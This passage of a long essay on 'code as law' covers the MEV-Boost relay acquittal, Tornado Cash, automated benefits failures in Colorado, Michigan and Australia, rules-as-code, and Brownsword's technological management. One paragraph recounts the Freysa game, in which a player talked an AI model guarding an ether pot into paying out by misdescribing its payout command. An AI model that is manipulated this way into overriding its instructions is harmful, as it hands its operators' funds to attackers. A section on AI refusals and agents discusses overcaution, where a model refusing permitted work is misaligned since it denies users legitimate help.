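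In April 2023 the brothers placed eight bait orders that attracted the bots. One of their own validators then signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. A relay, the go-between that holds the hidden block, handed over the contents without checking those fields. The brothers replaced their bait purchases with sales, which left the bots holding coins they could hardly sell. According to prosecutors, this took 12 seconds and brought in about $25 million.

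At a hearing in 2026, reported in DL News' *Court dispatch*, the prosecution argued that MEV-Boost's specifications described it as preventing validators from modifying blocks, and that its makers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The defence replied that the software had no terms of service. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the automatic penalty the brothers had paid for their invalid signature worked like a rule. Their lawyer called it only a disincentive. Treating code as law is difficult here because a program that deducts a penalty does not show whether its authors meant to forbid the act or allow it for a fee, whereas a driver who pays a speeding fine has still broken the law.

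Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, a year after a jury had failed to agree. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but held that it was not fraud. Oddly, this means that carelessly written software makes fraud harder to prove. If the relay had checked the fields and the brothers had passed the check with plausible false numbers, the prosecution would probably have had a stronger case.

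The ruling does not give people who exploit code a general defence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right or whether it broke laws they had not been charged under. She also relied on the trades having taken place outside any regulated market with rules against such conduct. She left it to legislators or the software's makers to forbid such schemes.

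In 2023, after a French court excused people who had drained a platform called Platypus Finance, the lawyer Preston Byrne had already argued in *In DeFi, code is not law* that code is one source of law among several, because courts consider the terms on which people agreed to use it. The American rulings fit this view, since both judges asked what the code allowed and what other rules existed. Byrne is somewhat unfair to Lessig, whose slogan did not claim that code has legal force.

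### Code that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash raises a different question, whether authors are responsible for a program they can no longer change. It pools many people's cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because criminals were using it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that smart contracts nobody can alter are not "property" that the Treasury can sanction, and the sanctions ended in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

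The authorities could still prosecute the people behind Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set the retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. His lawyers cite a Supreme Court decision that an Internet provider was not responsible for customers who pirated music.

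The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for finance run by smart contracts, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. This warning seems too broad, because prosecutors also accuse Storm of running a website for the service and profiting from it. A developer who published the same code and had no further involvement would be a harder case.

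### Giving the rule to an interpreter

The relay released the block because its code lacked a check. If an AI model had guarded the block instead, with MEV-Boost's written specification as its instructions, it might well have flagged the two zeros as suspicious, and the software's stated purpose would have given it a reason to refuse. A model can take some account of the "spirit" that Clarke mentioned. But it might also have turned away an honest validator with an unusual set-up, or accepted a dishonest one that gave a plausible explanation.

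In November 2024, the developers of a public game called Freysa put an AI model in charge of a pot of ether and instructed it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade it, and most of the fees went into the pot. The first 481 messages failed. In the 482nd, a player told the model that the command for paying money out was meant for receiving money, then offered to contribute $100. The model used the command, and the player won the whole pot, worth about $47,000.

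Anyone who knew about the DAO's bug could exploit it every time, and a careful reader of the code could have found it in advance. Programmers now know to update the balance before paying. Freysa's instruction had no bug of that kind, and nobody could have told from reading it which message would succeed. The developers could have reworded it, but would have had to wait for more messages to learn whether the new wording was better.

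Ordinary code could have limited the damage in both cases. If the program that held Freysa's pot had capped payouts at one ether a day, the winning message would have earned one ether instead of about 13. If the DAO had limited daily withdrawals, its investors would have had time to notice the drain before it reached 3.6 million ether.

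## What happens when legal rules are turned into software?

Software now decides many public benefits cases, usually without giving claimants the choice that the DAO's investors had when they agreed to let code decide. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the programmers who build these systems make policy, often without meaning to. A Berkman Klein Center post introduced her subject as "Law as Code", the reverse of Lessig's slogan.

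### Nine hundred wrong rules

In September 2004 Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who received food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in federal or state law. Another broke Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

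A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered false data to make the system produce the right results, and officials issued 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The system also asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron requested the state's records but found no notes explaining who thought of the question or why.

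American law has separate procedures for making a policy and for applying it to someone. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. It must also tell a person why and offer a hearing if it wants to end her benefits. Colorado's programmers made a policy for every cancer patient without inviting comments. The system then applied it without recording the facts and rules behind each decision, so a patient could not find out why she had lost her insurance.

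A hearing might not have helped her much. Citron cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed the system's decisions before they took effect, and hundreds of thousands of errors got through.

Cost was another obstacle. American courts decide whether a claimant may have an extra safeguard partly by weighing its value against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a wrong rule in the software, and one claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expert looks too expensive. But if the same rule has cost 5,000 people $3,000 each, finding it is worth $15 million. Citron wanted courts to include those other people's losses when they weigh the value of a safeguard.

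### What Citron proposed

Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts, the rules applied at each step and the staff who entered the data, so that agencies could give claimants real reasons. She also wanted agencies to teach hearing officers that computers make mistakes, and to require officers who relied on a computer's decision to explain in detail why they did.

Her other proposals concerned how policy is made. Vendors would publish their source code. Independent experts would write test cases with known right answers, and the agency would run them before launch and again whenever the law changed. Boards open to the public, perhaps including benefit claimants, would comment on a system's design. Citron also wanted agencies not to use software for decisions that require an official to weigh circumstances. She had heard that computer specialists in Massachusetts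 talked officials out of benefit policies that would be expensive to automate, which suggests that software can influence the law before anyone turns the law into code.

Of these, testing seems to give the most benefit for the effort. Colorado tried its system in a few counties for 20 days before using it everywhere. A single test case, an invented cancer patient whose correct entitlement the testers already knew, might have exposed the wrong rule.

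### Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency used it to accuse people of fraud and add large penalties without anyone checking its conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases and that an initial state review found a 93 percent error rate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applied to findings that no person had reviewed. By then, the state had confirmed that over 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false and was still checking others.

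People accused by MiDAS also had trouble defending themselves. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Only 8 percent of appealed findings were upheld, though innocent people were probably more likely to appeal.

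Compensation was slow and partial. Victims sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim money from the state, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but the lawyers listed only about 8,100 people as eligible, partly because the settlement covered only seizures on or after 9 March 2015. The average payment would be about $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

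Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed back welfare payments by averaging each person's income over time. Suppose a woman earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office's records would show A$20,800 for the year, an average of A$800 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat her as having earned A$800 a fortnight while she was on benefits, and bill her for money she had been entitled to. The law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight.

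Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The next year the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. In 2023 a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). A later inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times over the scheme, according to SBS.

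Citron's remedies fit Robodebt less well than they fit Colorado. Colorado's programmers had misstated the law, whereas the Australian software did what officials wanted, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard that some officials had ignored warnings about its legality. Audit trails and tests might have made the fault easier to prove. But the summary of the commission's report records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the government continued the scheme for almost three more years, until a court case forced it to stop.

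Money was a factor in both places. Governments saved staff time and expected to recover payments, while the people they billed had to prove the computer wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Writing the law and the code together

If translating rules into code causes errors, one solution is to do it earlier and more openly. The "rules as code" movement wants governments to write some legislation in a form that computers can execute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the practice to 2018, when New Zealand began its Better Rules programme and Denmark started requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready". In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a report that, as quoted in *Eiger* (2022), proposes a "machine-consumable version" of some government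 rules alongside the ordinary text. With an official version, organisations that apply the same rule would no longer each have to interpret it separately.

Several tools help turn legal rules into software. OpenFisca, an open-source program that began in France, calculates taxes and benefits from encoded rules. Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, lets a programmer write a general rule and then add its exceptions separately, as legislators do. France's tax administration has used Catala for parts of the tax law. In 2020 New South Wales encoded its regulation on community gaming, such as raffles, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool.

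The legal rules that have been successfully turned into software mostly involve arithmetic. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) found that the available code mostly covered laws that can be expressed as calculations. It also found that the OECD's report had left open what form machine-readable law should take.

### One benefit rule in code

Even arithmetic requires choices. Take the rule on students that Colorado got wrong. In simplified form, a college student can receive food stamps only if she works at least 20 hours a week. A programmer might write:

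`if student and weekly_hours < 20: refuse`

The number is right, but the programmer still has to define `weekly_hours`. Suppose a student has a contract for 20 hours a week at a café and works 30, 10, 24 and 16 hours over four weeks.

| What the program counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours in each of the four weeks | Refused, because two weeks fall short |
| Average hours over the four weeks | Accepted, with exactly 20 |
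| Hours in the latest week | Refused, with 16 |
| Hours in her contract | Accepted, with 20 |

A caseworker could ask why a student's hours varied, but a program's treatment of irregular hours has to be decided in advance, and that decision affects every student with irregular shifts. If the drafters had written the rule and the code together, they would probably have noticed the gap in the rule and could have asked the public which reading was fairer. A programmer working alone may fill the gap without noticing that there was a choice.

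Gaps in electoral law have changed election results. Italy's electoral law does not fully specify how to count votes, and *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies different permissible methods to the votes from 2022. Some seats go to different people depending on the method. The paper also describes a council election in New South Wales in which certified software followed a defective reading of an ambiguous law and changed the outcome.

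### Different teams, different laws

Programmers can turn the same law into software that enforces it very differently. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which Robohub summarises, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement using data from a real drive. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics. Depending on the programmer, a driver who stays slightly over the limit for ten minutes could be charged with one offence or hundreds.

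Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether legal training would help teams turn a statute into software. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US bankruptcy statute and asked for a program to identify which of a person's debts bankruptcy could not cancel. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract covers debts from fraud, child support and student loans, and a person may have all three, so a program has to check each one separately.

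Only two of the 15 programs did so, one from each kind of team. Some computer scientists believed that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school, and built that into their programs. Several law students understood the statute but gave their partners vague or incomplete designs, mostly written outlines of the questions to ask. In half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing, and no participant recognised the errors in their own program.

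The participants were students with a few hours, so their error rate is weak evidence about a company that has refined its tax software for decades. It is more relevant to volunteer projects and legal hackathons, where small teams also work quickly. The result does weaken the advice to simply add a lawyer to the team, because the lawyer and the programmer also need to be able to check each other's work.

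Language models can now translate legal rules into code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* tested GPT-4 on four statements. Three of the translations ran but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those three placed an obligation on the wrong people. In one of those two, the model's comments in the code described the correct result. Four statements are too few to give an error rate, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But even a better model cannot find out whether the café student's hours should count weekly or on average if nobody has decided.

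### Open texture

The bankruptcy extract also uses a vaguer phrase, allowing a court to cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Most federal appeals courts require the debtor to prove that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living if she repays, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regions use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

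None of the nine teams of computer scientists in Escher's study recognised the phrase "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six repeated it to the user, two borrowed an unrelated legal definition, and one left it out, so its program treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams found the courts' tests but turned them into stricter questions than judges ask.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but people could disagree about whether it covers bicycles or a toy car. Hart thought that general words always have such borderline cases, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation and have not decided what they want in the ones they did not imagine.

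Legislators also choose vague words on purpose. "Undue hardship" lets a judge take account of an illness that the law doesn't list. A word such as "reasonable" can let legislators who disagree about details pass a law anyway, and it is harder to exploit than a precise limit. Replacing "undue hardship" with an income threshold in a program would make the rule clearer, but it would also change the law.

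Vague rules also cause problems. Two debtors with identical finances may get different results because they live in different regions, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer may not know whether to try. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, accepts automation for simple matters such as a fishing licence but objects to it where the law requires judgment, because he thinks a responsible person should then give reasons in ordinary language. A program can allow for this by stopping at the vague word and asking an official for a decision and her reasons, much as Citron suggested.

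### Teaching a model the law

A language model can apply a word like "hardship" without anyone first converting it into numbers. Developers can therefore take a different approach and design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls "legal alignment". A model that markets a product, for example, would avoid the false statements that fraud law forbids human sellers to make, whether or not that law applies to software. Judges' methods of interpreting statutes could also guide a model in cases that its instructions do not cover.

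The main argument for this is legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues, including Jonathan Zittrain, object that AI companies now choose their models' principles with too little public input, and often opaquely. Democratic legislatures make law in public, and voters can replace the legislators.

Citron's problem still arises, though, because somebody has to decide which country's law the model follows, which areas of law count, and how literally to read the law. Kolt and colleagues list these decisions and call for institutions to oversee them. Until such institutions exist, the developer will make most of them, as Colorado's programmers did.

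In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested on a small scale how a model could apply legal rules to its own answers. They sorted 1,000 requests designed to draw harmful answers into five subjects, such as fraud and discrimination. The model answered each request, criticised its answer in the light of relevant articles of the French penal code, and rewrote it. They compared this method with the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to principles that the developer wrote.

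| Model | Harmful answers at first | After revision by written principles | After revision by penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Another model, GPT-5, gave these ratings. The improvement is large, but it may not come only from the law. The rewriting instruction also told the model to leave out anything that might encourage harmful or unethical acts, even in fiction, whereas French criminal law does not stop a novelist from describing a fraud. Every request was an attack, so the test cannot show how often the method would spoil answers to harmless requests. The researchers also chose the articles of law themselves and supplied them with each request instead of training the model on them.

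Suppose an agency gave a model the café worker's hours and the rule on students. The model might average the hours and ask about the short weeks, as a good caseworker would. Judging by Larsen's repeated requests to small models, it might also refuse the next student with the same hours.

### Citron's protections and AI models

A person's protection depends mostly on who is using the model. In the United States, due process binds government agencies whatever tools they use, but not a private company that declines a request. The EU's data protection law goes further by giving people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, including those made by private companies such as lenders.

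| Protection | American claimant whose benefits agency uses a model | Chatbot user whose request the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | The agency owes her reasons, but the model's explanation may not match what produced its answer | Sometimes a brief reason, and some developers publish their general rules |
| Audit trail | The agency can record the facts, instructions and reply, but the weights contain no written rule to record | The company may keep records for its own purposes |
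| Hearing | She can usually get one, before an officer who may trust the computer too much | None, though she can rephrase the request or complain |
| Tests with known answers | The agency can run them, but should repeat each case several times | The developer chooses and runs the tests |
| Public comment | Normally required for a new rule, but easy to miss when a model's training or prompt changes how the rule works | The developer decides whether to ask for any |

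The difference is partly justified, because losing health insurance matters more than failing to get song lyrics. It becomes harder to defend when people rely on a chatbot for information about their rights. Citron warned that people without expert knowledge of the rules will believe an agency's software when it suggests that they probably do not qualify. If a chatbot tells the café student that her 16-hour week rules her out, she may never apply, and there will then be no agency decision for her to appeal.

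## Does it matter if technology removes the choice to disobey?

Colorado's benefits software applied rules that were legally wrong, but caseworkers could get round them by entering false data. Some technology leaves people no such workaround. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has argued since 2005 that people lose something when a design makes it impossible to break a rule, even if the rule is good and the design works perfectly.

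### Carts that stay on the path

Brownsword gives the example of a golf cart that uses satellite positioning and cannot leave a set path. A club that wants to keep carts off the greens could put up a sign instead. Golfers would then know what they ought to do, but could ignore the sign and risk a fine. With the new carts, they learn only what they can and cannot do.

In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for building a view about how people should behave into a product, place or process when it could have been expressed as a rule. An alarm at a shop's exit only supports the law against theft, because a thief can still run. Exit doors that stay shut until the customer pays replace that law in the shop. Brownsword and Harel (2019), in *Law, liberty and technology*, give the similar example of a supermarket trolley that cannot be taken out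 of the car park. A customer who discovers this learns nothing about whether she ought to take the trolley.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes norms that regulate an act people could perform anyway from norms that constitute the act, so that nobody can perform it without following them. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, illustrates her distinction with a speed limit and a password. A driver can exceed the limit and may be punished, but someone without the right password cannot log in.

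Hildebrandt counts a design as a norm whether or not people can disobey it. Brownsword thinks a design that leaves only one possibility is no longer a norm for the person who meets it. They disagree partly about words, but Hildebrandt's account covers more cases, since she holds that technology can constrain people even when nobody deliberately made a rule.

### The chaplain's objection

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to explain what he thinks people lose when technology removes the choice to disobey. In the novel, the state puts a violent teenager, Alex, through aversion therapy that leaves him unable to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain protests that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". The doctor in charge replies that he is concerned only with cutting crime.

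Brownsword broadly agrees with the chaplain in *A Clockwork Orange*, but he rejects the claim that choosing wrong is better than doing right through conditioning, because Alex's victims have to be alive to lead moral lives. He argues instead that doing the right thing for the right reason is better than doing it as a conditioned response. For example, leaving someone's wallet alone because it isn't yours is better than leaving it alone because you can't pick it up.

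He adds that people in a community governed by rules can affect its moral character in two ways, by helping to make the rules and by choosing to follow them. In his imagined community that relies wholly on technology, they can do neither. But only the loss of choice is unavoidable, because a parliament can debate a speed-limiting device just as it debates a speed limit.

Brownsword then considered one possible compromise, which was to use technology only to catch offenders. Everyone would still be free to break the law, but most people would obey out of fear of near-certain punishment. He recalled Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, whose wearer could do wrong undetected. Moral reasons matter most when no one will find out, and perfect detection would eliminate such situations. This compromise would also leave Alex free to kill someone and then take his punishment, which does nothing for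 the victim.

The other possibility was to make only the gravest wrongs impossible and leave people free to commit the rest. Brownsword objected that the moral case for respecting other people's lives is the strongest, so people would lose the choice where it matters most. He also imagined giving potential victims a light flak jacket that nobody could remove. Attackers could still strike, but they would hurt only themselves. He feared this would make an attack less of a wrong, and that people would learn little by deciding against one.

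Brownsword did not reach a firm conclusion. His *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (2024) still describes people as torn between discontent with law made and run by fallible humans and attachment to its human character.

His objection to the second compromise seems weaker than he acknowledged. Accepting it would expose potential victims to a risk of death, without their consent, for the sake of other people's moral education. Most people also don't refrain from murder by considering it and deciding against it, so they would hardly notice if it became impossible.

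### Locks and guard rails

Technology that prevents wrongdoing is very old, as Brownsword acknowledges when he mentions door locks. Nobody seems to think that locks have made people less honest. A burglar who finds a door locked can still try the window or the house next door. A guard rail on a mountain road takes away no moral choice, since almost nobody wants to drive over the edge.

The stronger worry is about the cumulative effect of these technologies. In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, the legal scholar William Lucy compares the ability to act on one's own judgment to playing the piano. People get better at it with practice, and a society that turns to technological management automatically and often will leave them less room to practise. On this view, a life full of devices like the golf cart might be harmful even though a single one is not.

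It is hard to say how often people need the choice to disobey. A golfer whose cart won't leave the path can still lie about his score. Keeping a promise to a friend or admitting a mistake at work doesn't usually depend on a device that somebody could redesign. Lucy's argument therefore supports caution more than alarm for now, but it will become stronger if software handles more of people's dealings with one another.

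Disobedience is also useful for reasons unrelated to anyone's character. Brownsword and Harel point out that people sometimes break a law as a political protest, and that widespread disobedience may show that a law is too burdensome. If 60 percent of drivers exceeded the limit on a wide, straight road, for example, the council might enforce the limit more strictly or conclude that it is too low. If cars could not exceed the limit, the council would see full compliance both on that road and outside a school, and could not tell from the traffic which limit was sensible.

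Lessig had written, in a passage Brownsword quotes, that "in the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience." The loss of this form of protest seems the best argument for leaving people able to disobey, because the argument holds even if they learn nothing from the choice. It resembles Zittrain's case for slack in enforcement, and has the same exceptions, such as murder.

### Does control weaken people's own motives?

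Brownsword and Harel also warn that surveillance may crowd out moral reasons for obeying the law. Economists have run experiments on a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and this continued after the fines ended. Parents may have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

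In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired people in a laboratory game. One player decided how much to give up to benefit the other, who could first impose a minimum. Most players gave less to a partner who imposed a minimum than to one who left the decision to them. Many of those who gave less said the minimum showed distrust and limited their choice.

The second experiment is closer to technological management, because the minimum made the meanest choices impossible. But the players were responding to a partner who had decided not to trust them, whereas a car that limits everyone's speed does not single anyone out as untrustworthy. Neither experiment shows whether being unable to do wrong in one setting makes people behave worse in another, which is the worry about moral practice. Researchers could test this by giving some golf clubs the restricted carts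 for a year, switching the restriction off, and then comparing the damage to their greens with the damage at clubs that had only ever used signs.

### A car that objects to speeding

Devices in cars can control drivers to different degrees. Brownsword and Harel quote the criminologist Pat O'Malley, who describes some that warn the driver, some that report her to a central registry, and some that brake the car.

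| How someone controls a car's speed | Can the driver still speed? | Why she might keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A sign and occasional police checks | Yes, with a small risk of a fine | Concern for others, habit or fear of a fine |
| A warning or resistance that she can override | Yes, by ignoring it or pressing harder | The same reasons, and a reminder |
| A device that reports every offence | Yes, at the price of a near-certain fine | Mostly fear of the fine |
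| A device that caps the speed | No | She needs no reason |

When the European Union was considering speed devices for all new cars in 2019, *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) used the plan as an example of the last kind. The law that the EU adopted later that year is milder. It requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or digital maps to work out the speed limit. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against her foot or slows down. She can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time she starts the car.

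The override is useful when the camera reads the sign for a side road or the driver needs to get out of the way of a lorry. It also preserves the choice to disobey, which Brownsword cares about, and perhaps makes that choice more deliberate than a road sign does. Many people speed without noticing, but a driver who feels the pedal resist and presses harder has made a decision, and she can't tell herself or a judge that she did not know she was speeding.

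The drawback is that some drivers will press harder every day, and some of them will kill people. But stronger devices save more lives only if the public accepts them. Brownsword recounts that in 1974 the US Congress rejected a system that immobilised a car unless its occupants wore seat belts. The Department of Transportation had estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Opponents saw the car as a private space where the government had no business.

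### Who chose the design?

Whether a person can override a device is only one consideration. Hildebrandt proposes "legal protection by design", under which technology that steers people should be democratically chosen and open to challenge by those it affects. Speed assistance does well on both counts, because the European Parliament and national governments adopted it, and a driver who gets a speeding fine after overriding it can contest the fine in court. The copy protection that online music stores used does badly, since the store, not its customers, chose it, and a reviewer who wanted to use twenty seconds of a song had no one to appeal to.

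The golf cart is an intermediate case. The members may have voted for the restriction, but a golfer with a bad knee who needs to drive up to the green has to find the club secretary. The club could meet her objection with a key that releases the cart. Hildebrandt's demand therefore allows strong controls, as long as their designers provide for people with a good reason to be exempt.

Laurence Diver develops a similar argument in more detail. As Hicks summarises it, code affects behaviour more directly than law can, but lacks the procedures that make law legitimate before it takes effect and provide a remedy afterwards. A software company can decide on a rule in a private meeting, and once the program is running there is little room to reinterpret the rule.

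Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, concludes that the check has to come while people are designing the software. He draws up standards to match the features that make code troublesome:

- Code applies rigid rules, so users should have real choices.
- Code is opaque, so its makers should disclose where it came from, what it is for and how it operates.
- Code acts at once, so it should sometimes make people wait long enough to understand what is about to happen.
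- Code is hard to change once it is running, so someone should be able to oversee and correct it.

Above all, people should be able to contest what the code does, so courts need evidence of how it worked. Diver thinks Lessig relied too much on transparency as a remedy and paid too little attention to how companies produce software. He also thinks nobody should release code that fails the tests.

That last demand is very broad, since nearly every program shapes its users' behaviour, and the makers of a crossword app should not have to justify the size of the grid. The demand is much more reasonable for software that people cannot easily avoid, such as a benefits system or a phone's operating system. Diver's standards also suit written programs best, because the developers of an AI model have no written rule to examine before they release it.

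### How much of this is new?

Lucy has written of the "death of law" through technological management. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, think that he and Brownsword exaggerate the break. They accept that a speed cap differs greatly from the criminal law, which leaves people to decide how to behave and judges them afterwards. But modern states also regulate in great detail beforehand. To prevent fires, for example, a government not only punishes careless landlords but also requires alarms of a certain specification and sends inspectors to check them. Such rules read like checklists, and turning a checklist into software is a fairly small step.

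Ződi and Bódig also argue that when a design removes people's choice, rules still guide those who design, own and run the technology. A golfer in a restricted cart has nothing to obey, but the manufacturer has to meet safety standards, and the club can face a claim if the cart stops dead and throws somebody out. They therefore reject Brownsword's description of such controls as non-normative, and write that any arrangement is normative for some people and not for others. This would change only if nobody were responsible for how the technology affects people.

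This is a sound answer to the claim that law is dying, but a weaker answer to the chaplain. Ződi and Bódig agree that the golfer no longer has anything to weigh up, and they deliberately leave aside the worries about freedom and autonomy. Their account helps to state one of those worries more precisely. When cars cap their own speed, someone can still be held to the moral decisions involved, but a few engineers and officials make them instead of millions of drivers.

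### Refusals, agents and steering

A chatbot that refuses a request usually removes one way of doing something without making it impossible. If a woman asks for a cruel letter to her former husband and the model declines, she has lost very little by Brownsword's measure, because she can write the letter herself and still has to decide whether to send one. The model may also explain why it declined, which a locked trolley can't do.

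The loss is greater for someone with fewer alternatives. An immigrant who can't write the official language may depend on a model to draft an angry complaint to her landlord. If it will write only a polite one, she will find it very hard to send the angry version, while a fluent writer would only be inconvenienced.

AI agents are more like the golf cart, because they act for their owners. Suppose a tenant wants to withhold her rent in protest at a broken boiler, although her lease forbids it, and she tells the agent that pays her bills to skip a month. If the agent refuses, the rent goes out as usual, and she complies with the lease despite having chosen to break it. She can still stop the payment through her bank if she notices in time. If banks took instructions only from agents, she would have no more choice than the golfer.

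A human assistant might refuse too, but she would be following her own conscience, and the next assistant might agree to help. Speed assistance suggests a better design for cases like the tenant's. The agent could warn the tenant that she may be breaching her lease, ask her to confirm, and then do as she says. She would still make the decision and take the blame for it. The same override would be absurd for an agent asked to order the ingredients of a nerve gas. Brownsword's second compromise, which makes only the worst acts impossible, therefore works better as a rule for agents than he thought it did for people.

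Brownsword's contrast between "ought" and "can" fits steering less well. A writing assistant that favours one side of an argument forbids nothing and makes nothing impossible, so by that contrast it is the mildest of the three. But Brownsword valued the choice to disobey because he wanted people to act on their own reasons, and experiments by Jakesch and colleagues showed that slanted assistants can change those reasons, usually without the writer noticing. A driver who cannot speed may still think the limit is too low and campaign against it, whereas a writer whose assistant has shifted her opinion has lost some of her motive to object. The measured effects are modest, and friends and newspapers change people's opinions too. Still, someone who cares about moral choice has at least as much reason to worry about a slant as about a refusal.

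Brownsword's account of technological management starts with a regulator who has a view about how people should behave, so it does not fit a slant that an AI model picked up by accident in training. Hildebrandt's account does fit, because it does not require anyone to have laid down a rule. Ződi and Bódig object that her account leaves out the designers. They have a point even when the slant is accidental, since a developer can test a model for it before release.

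## Can governments control people by controlling how AI models behave?

Developers can test their models for a slant that training introduced by accident, but a government may want to introduce one deliberately. Lessig warned in the 1990s that governments would often find it easier to regulate the people who write code than the people who use it, and that users might then not notice they were following a government's rule.

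### Wiretaps and spare keys

As telephone networks went digital, they began to split calls into packets that travel by whatever route is quickest, so police with a warrant no longer knew which wire to tap. Congress could have paid for more detectives or lengthened prison sentences, but it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which made telephone companies design their networks so that the police could still listen in. Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, called this "law regulating code". Callers did not have to do anything differently, and the government dealt only with the phone companies, which were few and easy to check.

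The Clipper chip was a more roundabout attempt. The Clinton administration wanted people to encrypt their conversations with a technology to which the government had a key. In most cases, the government could use the key only with a court order. A ban on all other encryption proved too controversial, so the government subsidised Clipper, hoping people would choose it because it was cheapest. Lessig called this "doubly indirect" because the government would change prices to change the code, and the code would change what the police could read. The plan failed because most people distrusted a secretly developed technology with a back door. Some officials and legislators then wanted to require back doors in all encryption software. In September 1997, a committee of the House of Representatives came within one vote of recommending such a law.

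CALEA probably worked better than Clipper because callers could not choose how their phone company built its network. Buyers could refuse Clipper, partly because they knew what it was for.

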